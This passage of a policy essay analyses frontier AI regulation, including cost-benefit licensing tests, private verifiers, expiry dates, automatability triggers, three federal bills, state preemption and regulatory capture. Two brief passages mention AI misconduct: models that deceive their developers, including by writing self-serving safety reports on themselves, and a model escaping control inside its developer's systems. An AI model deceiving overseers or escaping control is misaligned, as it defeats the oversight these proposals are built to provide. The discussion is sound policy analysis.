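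A developer passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a surprisingly loose standard. Under a literal reading, a model worth $50 billion a year could pass with a yearly chance of almost 5% of causing a $1 trillion accident. Because the test compares totals, a developer can also pass without making cheap improvements. In the earlier liability example, a $20 million safeguard prevented $50 million of expected harm a year. A developer whose model brought billions in benefits could skip that safeguard and still pass easily. Officials could get better results by asking whether each further precaution is worth its cost.

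Independence is another problem, because developers would choose their own reviewers. The bill would revoke an organization's license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and recommended adequate fixes. That threat works poorly for rare disasters, because a bad review may not be discovered until the disaster happens. The organization would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Immunity makes it easier to attract reviewers to a dangerous field, but it removes a reason for them to be careful.

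Experts are also in short supply. The Institute for Security and Technology, discussing a similar plan from OpenAI, notes that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. Representative Josh Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). But government testers would need salaries that compete with the developers', and a government office can also fall behind.

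Private groups have tested models voluntarily, but nobody has run a licensing system for them in the United States, and Illinois's compliance audits do not begin until 2028. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, which may soon provide some evidence on audit prices and the number of qualified auditors.

### Expiry dates and deadlines

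An expiry date limits the harm from a rule that outlives its purpose, because the rule ends unless legislators renew it. Legislators can also put an expiry date on preemption. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models for three years unless Congress renewed the provision (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The preemption clause in the July text has no expiry date.

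Useful laws can also expire by accident. A federal law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed in October 2025 during a government shutdown, despite bipartisan support. Congress revived it in November. A developer that expects a safety rule to lapse also has less reason to spend money complying with it.

A law can instead set a deadline for the officials. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make developers give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. For the hypothetical model worth $50 billion a year, the longest possible delay would cost about $8.2 billion. That is a lot to lose if the model is harmless, but companies could plan for it. An understaffed agency,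 however, could miss the deadline and let a risky model through.

Expiry dates and review deadlines are common in other areas of law. For frontier AI, they exist only in proposals.

### Rules that wait for cheap compliance

The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier expect AI to do much of the work of complying with regulations. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, they propose "automatability triggers", clauses that delay a rule until automation has cut the cost of compliance below a set level. For example, a legislature could pass a reporting requirement now that takes effect once an available AI tool can produce an acceptable report for under $10,000.

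The idea suits small companies best. It would also give companies less reason to stay just under California's $500 million revenue threshold, since crossing it would cost less. The largest developers would gain little because they can already afford the paperwork.

Automation would also leave the largest costs, those from delay, in place. The highest estimate of the work required by New York's 2025 bill was 2,810 hours, or about $700,000. If AI did 90% of that work almost free, a developer would save about $630,000. Releasing the $50 billion model one day sooner would be worth more than 200 times as much. So automation matters most if it shortens a review. When a developer is waiting for officials, faster paperwork cannot do that unless the officials automate their work too.

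Some parts of oversight take time or money even when the paperwork is automated. Testers may need weeks of trials with people to find out whether a model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work. Large tests use a lot of computing power, and a safeguard that blocks harmless requests can drive customers away. A company also remains legally responsible for work it automates, and it cannot undo the disclosure of a trade secret.

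The AI that writes a developer's safety report may be the model the report describes. The state laws already require reports of models that deceive their developers in certain ways, so it would be odd to accept a model's account of itself without independent checks.

Someone must also decide when the trigger condition has been met. An official who opposes a rule could refuse to certify any tool, and a dangerous ability may emerge before compliance becomes cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal is therefore more convincing for routine reports than for protection against catastrophes. No frontier AI law uses such a trigger, but the July FRONTIER text has a similar provision, under which the duty to hire a verification organization begins a year after the government first licenses one that can take on clients.

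### Three federal bills

As of early December 2026, members of Congress have proposed three major frontier AI bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their shared outline as a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and government power to block dangerous models.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Its strongest power is the emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would run as follows:

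1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The secretary can skip that step if the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide. The secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on new findings.
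4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but before that point it can bring only constitutional claims.

A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales, about $6.2 billion in the $50 billion example, before a judge considered whether the evidence justified the order. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could go to prison.

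The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on that ground. The Fable 5 shutdown seemed to call for this kind of replacement for improvised export controls. Under this procedure, Anthropic would normally have had a chance to repair the flaw first.

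Despite this protection, officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign spies. The bill also only partly settles whether to compare a model with its rivals. It counts help with a cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help "is not publicly available", but it does not specify whether help that other companies' models already provide counts as public, which was a central dispute in June.

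Trahan published a revised outline on November 19 that changes how it treats state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the evaluations. Schiff argues that voluntary promises fail because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). Requiring approval is the surest way to stop a bad release, but of the three designs, it risks losing the most value to delay.

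The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the draft includes a liability clause for harm to third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or the resources it puts into development. It could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

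Such a limit closely resembles the adjustable speed limits in Koh and Sanguanmoo's theory. It would also directly affect the pace of invention, the only channel through which a frontier rule could cause growing losses. Supporters can answer that the worst dangers may come through the same channel. Either way, CAISI would need to judge capabilities well. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the emergency power would begin almost at once.

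| | FRONTIER Act, July text | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties set by revenue and spending | Developers of advanced AI | Developers of advanced AI | Developers of frontier AI |
| Who evaluates | Private auditors, and licensed organizations for the largest developers | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside companies |
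| What the government can block | Development, release or internal use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Dangerous models | Any advanced model without approval | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden on three subjects | Kept | Kept | Kept |

None of the three has passed either house. Any that do not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules. Overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House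 and 11 in the Senate.

### Whether federal law should override the states

The economic case for federal preemption is that a developer sells the same model everywhere, so fifty sets of rules could multiply its costs without making anyone safer. The strictest large state could also set policy for voters in other states. The Cato Institute wants a light federal rule for reasons like these. So far, though, the duplicate costs are small because the three state laws are nearly the same.

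The July FRONTIER text would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, apply general laws and set terms for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also receive federal reports and sue for penalties. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that views the bill favorably, says it would take precedence over new state laws. Trahan's office said the existing frontier laws in the three states would be "federalized". The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit over which reading is right.

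Opponents of preemption point out that only the states have acted. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and Congress has not replaced those laws since. If Congress overrode them and then failed to update its own statute, the country could be left with one outdated rule. States also test different designs. Illinois's compulsory audits will show what auditing costs, which a single national rule without audits could not. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal frontier framework yet proposed, but judged that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

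The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft would instead set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Jacobs calls her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A minimum protects the state laws but gives companies little of the uniformity they want, so industry and many Republicans have less reason to support a federal bill. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing limits on state enforcement in exchange for federal rules on reasonable care and government testing, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

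As a possible compromise, Congress could override state rules for only a few years, and only on subjects its own law covers. Companies would have one set of duties, and states would regain their powers if Congress failed to keep its rules up to date.

### Capture and political misuse

Regulated companies can come to steer the rules that bind them, which economists call regulatory capture. Oversight of frontier AI is vulnerable to this because few people understand the technology, and many of them work for or are paid by a handful of developers. Verification organizations may depend on the same developers as clients. Large companies can also shape laws before they pass.

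Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill in the fall of 2026. Under it, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge to do so. The draft would also override some state laws (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill put the company's business interests first and would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and better than what other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

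Anthropic's preference for a judge is easy to understand after the June shutdown. A judge would protect every developer from a hostile official, including those that had no part in writing the draft. A company can have a selfish reason to support a good safeguard, so it is better to judge the safeguard by what it does. This one trades some speed in an emergency for protection against misuse.

The July FRONTIER text makes the opposite tradeoff. It leaves the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, even if the department's own AI security official disagrees. A provisional order needs no technical assessment. The bill also defines "imminent catastrophic risk" loosely, as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A secretary could therefore claim that a model poses a present risk even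 when no accident is near. An administration could use that wording against a developer it is quarreling with.

Congress could keep the power but narrow it by defining "imminent" as likely to occur within a set number of days, requiring officials to publish a technical reason, and letting a judge review a provisional order within a week. In the $50 billion example, cutting the wait for a judge from 45 days to seven would reduce the cost of a mistaken order from about $6.2 billion to under $1 billion. Officials would need to gather their evidence faster, which is another reason to have testers who know the models before a crisis.

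### Strengthening society instead

All these designs act on the developer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the most neglected defense against AI risks is societal resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They expect AI to transform society, but they expect people and organizations to change more slowly than the technology, and they call for reform of institutions.

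Resilience to cyberattacks means repairing software quickly, keeping backups and having enough trained staff at hospitals and water utilities. These measures don't add paperwork for developers or delay models. They also work against attackers who use a foreign model, or one too small to meet any compute threshold. Alongside his mandatory reviews, Gottheimer wants Congress to give CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, enough staff and money to help local governments defend water systems, hospitals and power grids.

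The approach moves the cost from developers to taxpayers and ordinary businesses, which may be unfair when a developer could prevent the harm more cheaply. It is also slow because thousands of utilities have to act. A developer, by contrast, can block a dangerous request for all its users at once. Backups would not help much against a new disease. If a model escapes control inside its developer's computers, the developer is usually the first line of defense.

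Resilience and oversight can support each other. Defenders can learn what to repair from an incident report that describes how an AI agent broke into a system, but only if they receive it. California's reports are confidential, so officials decide what to pass on. Requiring officials to warn affected organizations quickly would add little to a developer's costs and could prevent harm even when nobody had foreseen the danger.
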